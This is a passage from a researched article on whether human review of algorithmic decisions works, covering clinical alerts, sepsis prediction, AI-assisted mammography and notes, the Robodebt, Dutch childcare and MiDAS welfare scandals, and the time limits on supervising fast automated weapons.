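Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found that people often gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Their volunteers had not first seen the algorithm fail, which may partly explain why the result differs from studies that found an aversion to algorithms.

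In a 2018 follow-up, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Letting users make small adjustments can thus make a system more acceptable to them while hardly changing its results.

### What an auditor needs besides the rate

To estimate what share of the machine's errors a reviewer catches, an auditor has to recheck cases the reviewer approved as well as those the reviewer overrode. In a file of 10,000 decisions with 300 overrides, the auditor could examine all 300 and a random 970 of the 9,700 approvals. Suppose 180 of the overrides were right and 32 of the sampled approvals were wrong. Scaling up the sample gives about 320 missed errors. The reviewer then caught 180 of about 500 errors, or 36%, and wrongly overrode 120 of about 9,500 correct recommendations.

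The sample is small, so the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 46%. But the auditor now knows that the review prevented a net 60 wrong decisions, which they could not have learned from the 3% override rate. The people who recheck the files should not see the software's recommendation or the reviewer's decision, because either could sway them.

If an organisation already measures errors before and after review, it can find the catch rate without matching individual files. For yes-or-no decisions, in which overriding a wrong answer produces the right one:

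- catch rate = (override rate + error rate before review − error rate after review) ÷ (2 × error rate before review)

If reviewers override 3% of the machine's decisions and the error rate falls from 5% to 2%, they have caught 60% of the machine's errors. If the error rate instead rises to 7.7%, they have caught 3%, the same share as a reviewer who picks cases at random.

Both methods depend on knowing which decisions were wrong. An office may have to wait for outcomes to learn that, and it will never see some of them. A welfare office can trace what happened to a jobseeker who received training, but not what training would have done for one the software excluded. One way around this is to compare reviewers who receive similar cases, as the bail researchers did.

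Reviewers' reasons help to explain override rates. A hotline worker who writes "the caller described a different child" adds evidence the model lacked, whereas a judge who writes "serious charge" may be double-counting something the score already includes. Reasons for approvals matter as much, because most errors that survive review are approvals. A lawyer for people affected by the British tools, in a statement released by Privacy International, said that officials sometimes accept IPIC's recommendations without giving any reasons. An auditor reading those files would be unable to tell whether the official had considered the case or approved the recommendation without examining it.

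## Do clinicians still check what the software proposes?

Hospitals are good places to look for missed errors, because a biopsy, a laboratory test or a patient's later illness often shows whether a decision was right. If human review works anywhere, it ought to work in hospitals, because doctors have far more of what a reviewer needs than the clerk in the invented benefits office: years of training, the authority to decide and usually a patient they can examine.

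### Warnings that nearly everyone dismisses

When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, software checks it against the patient's other drugs and recorded allergies, and interrupts with a warning if it finds a conflict. The doctor then changes the prescription or dismisses the warning. That decision should draw on information the software lacks, such as that this patient has taken both drugs for years without trouble.

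Doctors dismiss most drug-drug interaction alerts. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found that 90% of alerts were overridden. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, put the share at about 80%, with individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%.

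Clinicians sometimes override allergy warnings even more often. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* counted 101,492 of these warnings in 2023, about 11 per patient with at least one, and clinicians overrode 98.9% of them. They overrode 98.5% of the warnings about life-threatening reactions, heeding only about 120 of some 8,100. Their most common reason was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", which doesn't specify any precautions.

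Many of these dismissals are probably right. Hospital records list itching or nausea as allergies, and a warning about a pair of drugs appears for everyone who takes both, although few of them come to harm. But in the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of dismissals that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, and only five of the 44 studies looked at what happened to patients.

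A warning system's precision is the share of its alerts that are correct. When precision is low, clinicians learn that most alerts are wrong and stop reading them closely, which hospitals call alert fatigue. Like the complacency of people who monitor reliable machines, this can start as a sensible use of limited attention, but it becomes dangerous when the rare correct alert looks the same as the false ones.

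### The sepsis alarm

Software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can have very low precision. Epic Systems, a large American vendor of health-record software, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

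The sepsis model had an area under the curve of 0.63, which is the chance that it scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67% of them. It found the other 843, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. A clinician who responded to the first alert for each patient would have had to examine eight people to find one case.

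Even the correct alerts often came too late to matter. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis whom the model identified had not received antibiotics in time, so it flagged about 38 patients for each one whose treatment it might have sped up.

Epic had reported an area under the curve of between 0.76 and 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap between claimed and measured accuracy mainly to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. It had in effect trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised.

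Epic released a redesigned sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, each of which had tuned it on its own records. It did much better than the old model, with an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92. But when the researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old model.

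Precision stays low because most patients do not have sepsis. It depends on the share of patients who have the condition (p), the share of those whom the software flags (s) and the share of all other patients whom it flags by mistake (f):

- precision = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

At the Michigan site, about 4% of patients had sepsis. The software flagged 60% of them, along with 17% of the patients without sepsis. Among 1,000 patients, it would flag 24 of the 40 with sepsis and 163 of the 960 without it, so about 13% of its alerts would be correct. To make half of them correct without missing more cases, it would have to flag only 24 of the 960, a false-alarm rate of 2.5%.

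The burden also depends on how often staff see the alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that 14.5% of the new model's alerts were correct when it counted each hospital stay once, but about 4% were correct when it counted every score the model produced. Hospitals can reduce repeat alerts by silencing them for some hours after the first. According to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the new model by August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

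Hospitals can also make the most important alerts harder to dismiss. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* compared alerts of different strength at one specialist hospital. Mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions that triggered them, ordinary warnings 54% and reminders 1%. Because mandatory alerts leave doctors little choice, the higher rate doesn't show better judgment. These alerts move the decision to the software, which is reasonable for drugs that nobody should give to the patient. Only 3,427 of the roughly 124,000 alerts were mandatory.

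### Mammograms with a wrong suggestion

When software helps read a medical image, it proposes a finding and the radiologist accepts or rejects it. The radiologist's signature should mean that they have also examined the image independently of the software. Many breast screening programmes already use independent second readings, with two radiologists reading every mammogram.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether radiologists still judge a mammogram independently after seeing a machine's assessment. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, which helps doctors choose the next step in a patient's care. Each mammogram came with a grade supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the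 next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the very experienced radiologists still graded more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the software's suggestion was wrong. That group had only five people, so its figure is the least certain. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the radiologists also read faster as the experiment went on.

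*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the researchers had invented the suggestions, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from AI. The error rate was also high, at nearly a third of cases. The results could overstate how often radiologists follow wrong suggestions, if a working product's errors were less tempting to follow, or understate it, because people usually miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

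In a smaller experiment on brain scans, false AI marks swayed inexperienced readers but not very experienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how nine readers judged scans with and without AI marks, some of which falsely indicated an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the healthy scans with false marks as unremarkable when the marks were hidden and 23% when they were shown. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both conditions. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings, but together the two experiments suggest that a junior doctor's review is a much weaker check than a senior doctor's.

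### What screening trials measured

A screening programme may find more cancers with AI even if its radiologists defer to the software. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard double reading or to screening in which AI helped with detection and determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the AI group's examinations went to a single reader, which cut the reading workload by 44%. An early analysis found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without.

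Some cancers found at screening may be harmless, so a stricter test is how many women are diagnosed between screening rounds, after a screen that found nothing. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This 12% difference could easily be chance, since the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. But the trial was designed to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and it did. Screening with AI also detected a larger share of the cancers (80.5% against 73.8%) without wrongly recalling more healthy women.

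The trial shows that the whole arrangement is at least as safe as the old one, but not what the single radiologist contributed. The software might have done as well with a less careful reader, or the radiologists might have corrected many of its mistakes. Patients have more reason to care about the safety of the arrangement than about how often the radiologist disagreed with the software. The evidence is still narrow. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work up to 2025, noted that only one randomised trial, with one AI system in one country, had demonstrated an increase in detection. It judged AI well supported as a second reader but not as a replacement for the radiologist.

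Britain has tested AI as that second reader, though mostly on old images. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* ran Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from the National Health Service. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the system cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%. But the radiologists in those records decided without seeing the AI's answer, and the experiment on wrong suggestions gives reason to doubt that they would have decided the same way after seeing it. The researchers then ran the system at 12 working sites, without letting it affect care, and had to reset its threshold because the new images differed too much from the old ones.

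### Heart sounds from a failing machine

In diagnosis, the doctor should notice when a system has stopped working. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether physicians do. With AI advice, 48 physicians classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy over four blocks of ten recordings. Its advice was right 90% of the time in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and never in the fourth.

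The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them had to classify each recording and rate their confidence before they saw the advice, and could then revise their answer. The researchers expected this step to protect the physicians' judgement, but in the last block the physicians who answered first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice straight away.

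The advice in the last block was always wrong, so accuracy there equals the share of wrong advice the physicians caught. They caught 58%, only slightly more than the half they would have caught by tossing a coin between "normal" and "abnormal". In the first block, the AI alone would have scored 90%, but the physicians overrode enough good advice to make the result worse. People in the pooled experiments also tended to make the result worse when the AI was the better of the two.

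Physicians' answers before they saw any advice were about equally accurate in every block, so the recordings did not simply get harder. From the second block onwards, these first answers were more accurate than the answers given with the AI's help, so some physicians must have had the right answer and abandoned it. The researchers suggest an explanation based on the physicians' ratings. When the AI, which had a published accuracy of 96%, repeatedly disagreed with them, physicians seem to have lost confidence in their own first answers sooner than they lost trust in the AI.

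Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed. The last block even contained an extra clue, because the sound did not match its picture on the screen.

The experiment has serious limits. Eighteen of the participants counted as physicians were final-year medical students, although the researchers found that experience did not affect the results. All participants worked in a quiet room with no patient, no other tests and ten recordings at each level of reliability. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may have played a part. Nobody can separate the effect of the wrong advice in the last block from that of the mismatched picture. A real system would seldom fall from 90% to 0% reliability in 40 cases. It might fail more gradually or only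 for some patients, which a busy doctor would probably find harder to spot.

### Messages and notes

Hospitals also use language models to draft text for doctors to sign. Some systems draft replies to patients' messages, while AI scribes listen to a consultation and write the note for the medical record. Before signing, doctors are supposed to apply their knowledge of the patient and of what happened in the room. Later readers take the signature to mean that they can rely on the text.

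In a simulation that Joshua Biro and colleagues published in 2025, 20 primary care doctors answered patient messages with the help of AI drafts, four of which contained errors. On average the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. The sample was small, and because the patients were fictional, the doctors had no prior knowledge of them to draw on, though doctors in a large practice also answer people they hardly know.

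Drafted replies have not clearly saved time either. At the University of California San Diego, Ming Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024) found that doctors with drafts spent about 22% longer reading and sent replies about 18% longer, but did not reply any faster. The extra reading may be a good sign if it means they were checking the drafts. At Stanford, Patricia Garcia and colleagues (2024) found that clinicians used the drafts for only about a fifth of their replies. A clinician who ignores most drafts may still send the rest unread, so a low rate of use, like a high override rate, is a poor measure of how carefully clinicians check.

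AI-written visit notes contain fewer errors per sentence, but each note has many sentences. Elham Asgari and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked for Tortus, a company that sells note-writing software, had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in 450 AI-written notes. They found that 1.47% of the sentences had no basis in the consultation, and judged 44% of those serious enough to affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. This amounts to about 84 serious fabrications, or about one for every five notes. The software also left out 3.45% of what the transcripts contained, though a smaller share of these omissions was serious.

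A doctor who has just seen the patient is well placed to notice a symptom in the note that nobody mentioned. An omission is harder to catch because the doctor has to remember the missing detail without a prompt. By the end of a clinic, the doctor may have only the note to rely on, and rereading it will not reveal what is missing.

In the best evidence, AI scribes save doctors a modest amount of time. Paul Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two scribes or to their usual methods. Doctors using one product spent 9.5% less time on notes than the comparison group, while the other product made no significant difference. Doctors reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred occasionally. Timing data from the records system can't show whether doctors saved time by typing less or by checking less.

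### Better care with a weak check

Patients may still gain from software that their doctors rarely correct. Rancier and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence-enabled digital stethoscope improves point-of-care screening*, tested a stethoscope with AI on 357 patients aged 50 or over who were at risk of heart disease. HealthDay (2026) reported that it detected 92.3% of cases of significant valve disease, against 46.2% for an ordinary stethoscope. These percentages could come from as few as 13 patients with the disease, 12 of them detected with the AI and six with the ordinary stethoscope, so the size of the gain is uncertain. But if the ordinary stethoscope misses about half of cases, a doctor who defers to a better instrument may do less harm than one who insists on judging independently.

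Clinician sign-off is most useful against errors that contradict something the clinician knows and the software does not. A prescriber can dismiss an allergy warning because the patient took the drug last month, and a doctor can delete an invented symptom from a note. Sign-off helps much less when the clinician and the software have only the same recording or image, especially if the clinician is inexperienced. It does little about cases the software never flags, such as the 1,709 sepsis cases at Michigan that produced no alert. A doctor might still find those patients by examining them.

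Individual doctors also have trouble noticing when a system is getting worse. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers should share this job, because they can track results across many patients. If a hospital compared 20 of the AI's heart-sound classifications a week with confirmed diagnoses, it would expect about two errors from a system that is right 90% of the time and eight from one whose accuracy has fallen to 60%. A doctor who examines one such patient a week would need months to see the same difference.

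## Why did human checkpoints fail in the welfare and benefits scandals?

A welfare office that wrongly accuses someone of taking too much money may learn of its mistake only if that person objects. In the 2010s, public agencies in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan used software to help recover benefits, and together they wrongly pursued hundreds of thousands of people. The Australian agency dropped officers' checks from most cases. Dutch officials reviewed flagged files without knowing why the software had flagged them. In Michigan, the computer issued fraud findings by itself, and a person looked at one only if the accused appealed in time.

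### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid benefits under the name Centrelink, had compared people's declared earnings with tax records since 1991. Officers used mismatches to decide which files to open, but a mismatch did not prove a debt. *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues, describes how officers checked these files. The paper's writers worked for the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government. An officer asked the person for payslips and, if these did not settle the matter, usually required the employer to supply payroll records. Officers could spread a yearly income evenly over the year only after trying "every possible means" of finding the real figures. They completed about 20,000 cases a year.

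In 2015 the department began using this last resort as its normal method, and in 2016 it moved the process online. The press called the scheme Robodebt. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly declaring that she earned nothing. Her tax record shows $26,000 for the year. If her employer had given the whole year as her period of work, the software would divide the total by 26 and assign her $1,000 of income in every fortnight. It would then calculate an overpayment for each of the 13 fortnights in which she had no income.

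The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, described how the scheme shifted officers' work onto recipients. According to its overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department wrote to people about the mismatch and asked them to explain it online. If they did not reply, or only confirmed the yearly total, the system averaged their income and raised a debt, often with a 10% penalty. The department went back five years or more, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters, and officers had instructions to send callers back to the website.

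The department was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of cases its officers had reviewed in a year. By 27 January 2017, the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had processed. The department had good reason to expect errors. Its own 2014 analysis had found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*.

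### Who warned, and who listened

In late 2014, before Robodebt began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging income might not comply with the law, because the law ties benefits to what a person actually earns each fortnight. The minister, Scott Morrison, received a briefing in February 2015 that said the plan needed new legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and claimed that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

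In a 2015 trial, about 60% of the people the department tried to contact did not respond. This should have alarmed officials, because the system would apply averaging to people who did not respond, but the department went ahead. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her managers in early 2016. A year later she wrote to the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, that Campbell was being misled. Senior officials met Taylor and assured her that they were considering her suggestions, but she retired in July 2017 convinced that nothing would change, according to The Canberra Times. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* records that in the same month a tax office director asked the department for an assurance about its use of tax data and told it to stop using the data until it gave one.

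Taylor had the competence and motive to stop bad debts but no authority over the scheme. The Ombudsman could investigate, but when it did so in early 2017 it received false information. Social Services first supplied only a new legal opinion in favour of averaging. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion but falsely explained that Human Services had since changed its plans. In April the Ombudsman reported that the system calculated debts accurately from the information available. Meers and colleagues repeated this finding in July 2017, but acknowledged that the system's accuracy depended on recipients being "ready, willing and able" to collect and enter old pay records.

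The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, set aside a number of Robodebts because averaged income could not prove a debt. The department followed these rulings in the individual cases but otherwise ignored them, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. In August 2018, a law firm gave the government draft advice against averaging, which the government neither finalised nor acted on.

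The government stopped raising debts solely from averages in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, found that the law did not support such debts. It later repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another $1.751 billion of debts. The commission knew of several people who died by suicide after the department claimed debts from them.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined the deception and found serious corrupt conduct by two officials. Mark Withnell had misled Social Services staff preparing the 2015 cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson had misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared the other four people it investigated, and it referred nobody for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

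### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch Tax and Customs Administration pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. It used a risk classification model to score applications, and a high score sent the file to an official for manual review. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that these officials received no information about why a score was high. They could look for missing receipts or contracts, but could not tell whether the score had a sensible basis.

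The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax administration had used applicants' nationality as an indicator of risk, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* reports that the authority fined the administration €2.75 million in December 2021. The administration also kept a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, and being on it raised a person's risk score. People on the list could not find out why they were on it.

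According to figures published by Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, the odds that the risk model selected parents of foreign descent in 2014 were about 8.4 times those for other parents. The odds that they were investigated by CAF, the administration's special anti-fraud team, were about 16 times as high. The disparity was larger in the investigations, which people carried out, so the model was not the only source of bias. CAF often investigated a childcare agency and all its customers together, which may account for part of the disparity.

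Reviews had severe consequences. Under the "all or nothing" approach, a parent who had made one mistake, such as failing to prove payment of a small part of the fees, could lose the whole year's allowance and have to repay it. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, describes how the administration also stopped payments to whole groups under the "80/20" approach, accepting the risk of pursuing law-abiding parents, and labelled some parents as malicious or grossly negligent, which meant that they could not arrange to repay in instalments.

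The inquiry blamed parliament and the government for an inflexible law with no hardship clause, the tax administration for treating the allowance as a mass process, and the administrative courts for applying the law more harshly than its wording required. Its remit did not include risk profiles or blacklists. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) attributes the false accusations against tens of thousands of parents to the algorithm. The algorithm helped to decide whom officials examined, but it did not set the penalty, and many victims came to the administration's attention through CAF.

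Dutch officials also had early warnings. In August 2013, staff at the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment warned that full repayment was a harsh penalty for parents who had not understood the rules. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer in the tax administration, advised it to compensate a group of parents whose payments it had wrongly stopped. The National Ombudsman published a critical report on the same group that August. The authorities treated the group as an isolated case. The country's highest administrative court, the Council of State, abandoned the "all or nothing" reading of the law in October 2019, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

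### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to check claims. Bridge Michigan reported that its designers intended it to run without human oversight. The system looked for conflicts between what claimants and employers had reported. According to people who later sued, it also spread a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks, so someone who had worked for one month and claimed benefits for the next two could appear to have hidden earnings.

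When MiDAS found a conflict, it sent the claimant a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked. If a claimant did not answer in time, the system could find fraud automatically and demand the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount. The agency could then take the money from wages and tax refunds. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but someone who no longer checked the account might first learn of the finding after the deadline.

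Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that 93% of those the state had reviewed so far were wrong. That well-known percentage applies only to the first batch. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave a reversal rate of about 47.5% for the cases the agency had reviewed that year up to May. In its final count that August, the agency found that about 85% of some 40,000 findings made by the computer alone were wrong, as were 44% of some 22,600 findings that involved an employee. These reversals withdrew the accusation of fraud but did not necessarily mean that the claimant had received the right amount.

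Claimants first went to court in 2015. That autumn, the agency said employees would start double-checking the computer's findings, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The state Auditor General's audit found that the agency still needed to tell people more clearly why it had accused them. In 2017 the agency settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing to wide reforms, and lawmakers required an employee to examine the facts before the agency could find fraud. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights, and the state then agreed to pay $20 million.

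### The three checkpoints compared

All three processes failed on several of the five conditions for a real review at once.

| Condition | Robodebt | Dutch childcare allowance | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | A yearly income total, unless the recipient found old payslips | A flagged file without the reason for the flag | Conflicting records and a questionnaire that many claimants never saw |
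| Time | None in most cases, because no officer looked | Not documented | None before the computer's finding |
| Competence | Experienced officers, whom the process bypassed | Officials who could check documents but not judge the score | Staff who took no part in most findings |
| Authority | Officers had to follow the averaging rule | Officials could stop payments, but the law had no hardship clause | Employees or judges could reverse a finding if the claimant appealed in time |
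| Motive | A budget that depended on the expected savings | Political pressure to find fraud | Fraud penalties that went into a fund the agency could use |

Robodebt failed most completely on information and authority. Under the old system, officers could obtain the payroll records that would settle a case. Under the new scheme, welfare recipients had to find those records themselves, although they had the weakest access to them. Polish job-centre counsellors at least had the power to change a jobseeker's profile, though they almost never did.

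The Dutch officials could examine the file, but they may have treated a score with no explanation as an accusation. An official who assumes there is a good reason for the flag is likely to look for an error, and almost any long series of childcare receipts will contain one. Amnesty's account doesn't show how often officials cleared a flagged file, so it can't establish how much the scores influenced them.

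Michigan's appeal judges, unlike the Dutch officials, could hear the claimant's side and overturn the accusation. But they entered the process late, so they saw only people who had received the notice, understood it and replied by the deadline, and by then some had already lost money.

### Would more human review have prevented the harm?

Staff were in the loop for parts of the Robodebt scheme. This casts doubt on the Royal Commission's key message as summed up by a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, that "there should have been a human in the loop". From July 2015, before the online system existed, staff carried out the reviews manually. The department still relied on the tax data when people did not respond, and it greatly increased its use of averaging. In 2017 the minister, Alan Tudge, restored a manual step before any debt calculation that used averages,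 but the department went on raising unlawful debts for more than two years.

Earlier officers had prevented wrong debts by collecting payslips and payroll records. A person who only approves an average calculated by software adds no new evidence. Restoring the earlier checks would have protected people, but the scheme could not have continued as planned. The department expected to make about 783,000 assessments in the 2016–17 financial year, roughly 39 times as many as its officers had been able to investigate. The commission found that keeping staff out of the process was critical to the predicted savings.

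In the Dutch affair, an official who knew that nationality had raised a parent's score could have objected to the selection, but would still have had to apply the harsh repayment rule if the parent's papers contained a mistake. The administrative judges had legal training, independence and the power to annul a decision, yet for years they upheld the "all or nothing" approach. Adding more reviewers who accepted the same reading of the law would have led to the same repayments.

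Michigan offers the best evidence in favour of human review. If the 44% error rate had applied to every case, the agency would have made about 28,000 wrong fraud findings instead of about 44,000. The estimate is rough, because employees may have handled different kinds of cases from the ones the computer decided alone. Even at the 44% rate, the agency would still have needed a better test for fraud, however many employees it hired.

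The software carried out a faulty rule in all three cases, but the fault arose at different points. Australian law required the use of actual fortnightly income, but officials adopted a policy that ignored this requirement. Michigan's law required an intentional falsehood, but the agency let its computer infer intent from conflicting records or an unanswered questionnaire. In both places, a competent lawyer with the power to stop the project before launch could have prevented most of the harm. Lawyers in Australia gave the right advice in 2014 but lacked that power.

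The Dutch fault lay partly in the statute. Parliament had left out a hardship clause, although the Council of State's change of mind in 2019 suggests that officials and judges could have read the law more leniently all along. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), or "blind to people and the law", is the report of a second parliamentary inquiry, which looked beyond childcare and found problems that better software would not have corrected. According to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024), the inquiry found that stricter fraud legislation had led agencies to act more harshly against mistakes that were often innocent, and that digitisation and budget cuts had left people with less help filling in forms.

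### What Australia learned

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises jobseekers who repeatedly miss appointments or fail to meet other conditions of their benefits, and can eventually cancel their payments. In 2022 parliament changed the law so that a decision-maker could consider the person's circumstances and choose whether to cancel, but the software kept cancelling payments automatically. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework: when the law is changed but the system isn't*, published in August 2025, examined the cancellation of 964 people's payments between April 2022 and July 2024, after the law had changed.

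Here the lack of a human decision was itself the legal fault. Averaging would have been unlawful no matter who approved it, but the new cancellation rule required someone to make a choice, and the system had no step where anyone could. A clerk who spent ten seconds approving each cancellation would hardly have met the requirement either, because choosing means weighing the jobseeker's reasons and what losing the payment would do to them.

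The operators had learned to be more open. Services Australia, which succeeded the department that ran Robodebt, operates the framework with the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. On 27 November 2024, employment officials told the Ombudsman's office about cancellations they thought might be unlawful. In the Robodebt investigation, officials had withheld the unfavourable legal advice until the Ombudsman asked for it. The Australian Council of Social Service, which had also protested against Robodebt in 2016, raised its own concerns about the cancellations on 6 December. The employment department had already paused a second type of automated cancellation, which affected 45 people, in September.

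Australia's Robodebt Royal Commission recommended publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that outside experts could examine them, creating a body to audit automated decisions, and giving front-line staff better ways to report problems. According to Services Australia, the government accepted all of the commission's recommendations at least in principle. If the rules had been published, any welfare lawyer who compared them with the statute would probably have noticed that the software had to cancel a benefit in cases where an official could choose whether to cancel it.

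The legal scholar Terry Carney, whose criticism of averaging had influenced a tribunal decision against Robodebt, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that such reforms better protect individual rights but do little about the more powerful structural causes of harm. Robodebt illustrates at least one of these causes. The government had included the savings in its budget before anyone tested the method, so each official who questioned averaging was also questioning the budget.

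## What is left of supervision when systems act faster than people?

In the welfare scandals, officials had months in which to stop the software, and governments could later repay the money. Other systems finish an action before anyone has understood it, and nobody can take back a missile that has hit the wrong aircraft. A supervisor has to notice that something is happening, understand it and act, and can stop it only if:

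- time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until nobody can stop the action

Engineers keep shortening the time available for people to intervene. Training and clearer displays can speed up human responses, but people still need seconds to recognise a problem and often minutes to understand it.

### From approving to watching to reading

In a hypothetical case, a missile-defence crew's radar shows an unknown object at second 0, and an interceptor must leave by second 90 to hit it. The operator needs 70 seconds in total: 20 to notice the object, 40 to work out what it is and 10 to act. In automatic mode, the system launches at second 30, and the operator can abort the interception until the interceptor arrives at second 80.

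| Situation | Last moment to act | Operator acts at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| System waits for approval, one object | Second 90 | Second 70 | The operator decides |
| System waits for approval, another object appears at second 30 | Second 120 for the new object | Second 140 | The new object gets through |
| Automatic mode, one object | Second 80 | Second 70 | The operator can still abort |
| Automatic mode, operator takes 35 seconds to notice | Second 80 | Second 85 | The operator learns what the system hit |

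When the new object appears, a crew that handles one object at a time cannot approve both launches in time, so it has to switch to automatic mode and watch. After a further 15 seconds of inattention, the crew can only read a report of what happened. The software is the same in the last two rows, and the operator is still formally on the loop.

### Patriot in 2003

The US Army's Patriot air defence system has two firing modes, which Hawley (2017) describes in *Patriot Wars*, drawing on more than 35 years of work on air defence as an engineering psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only after an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

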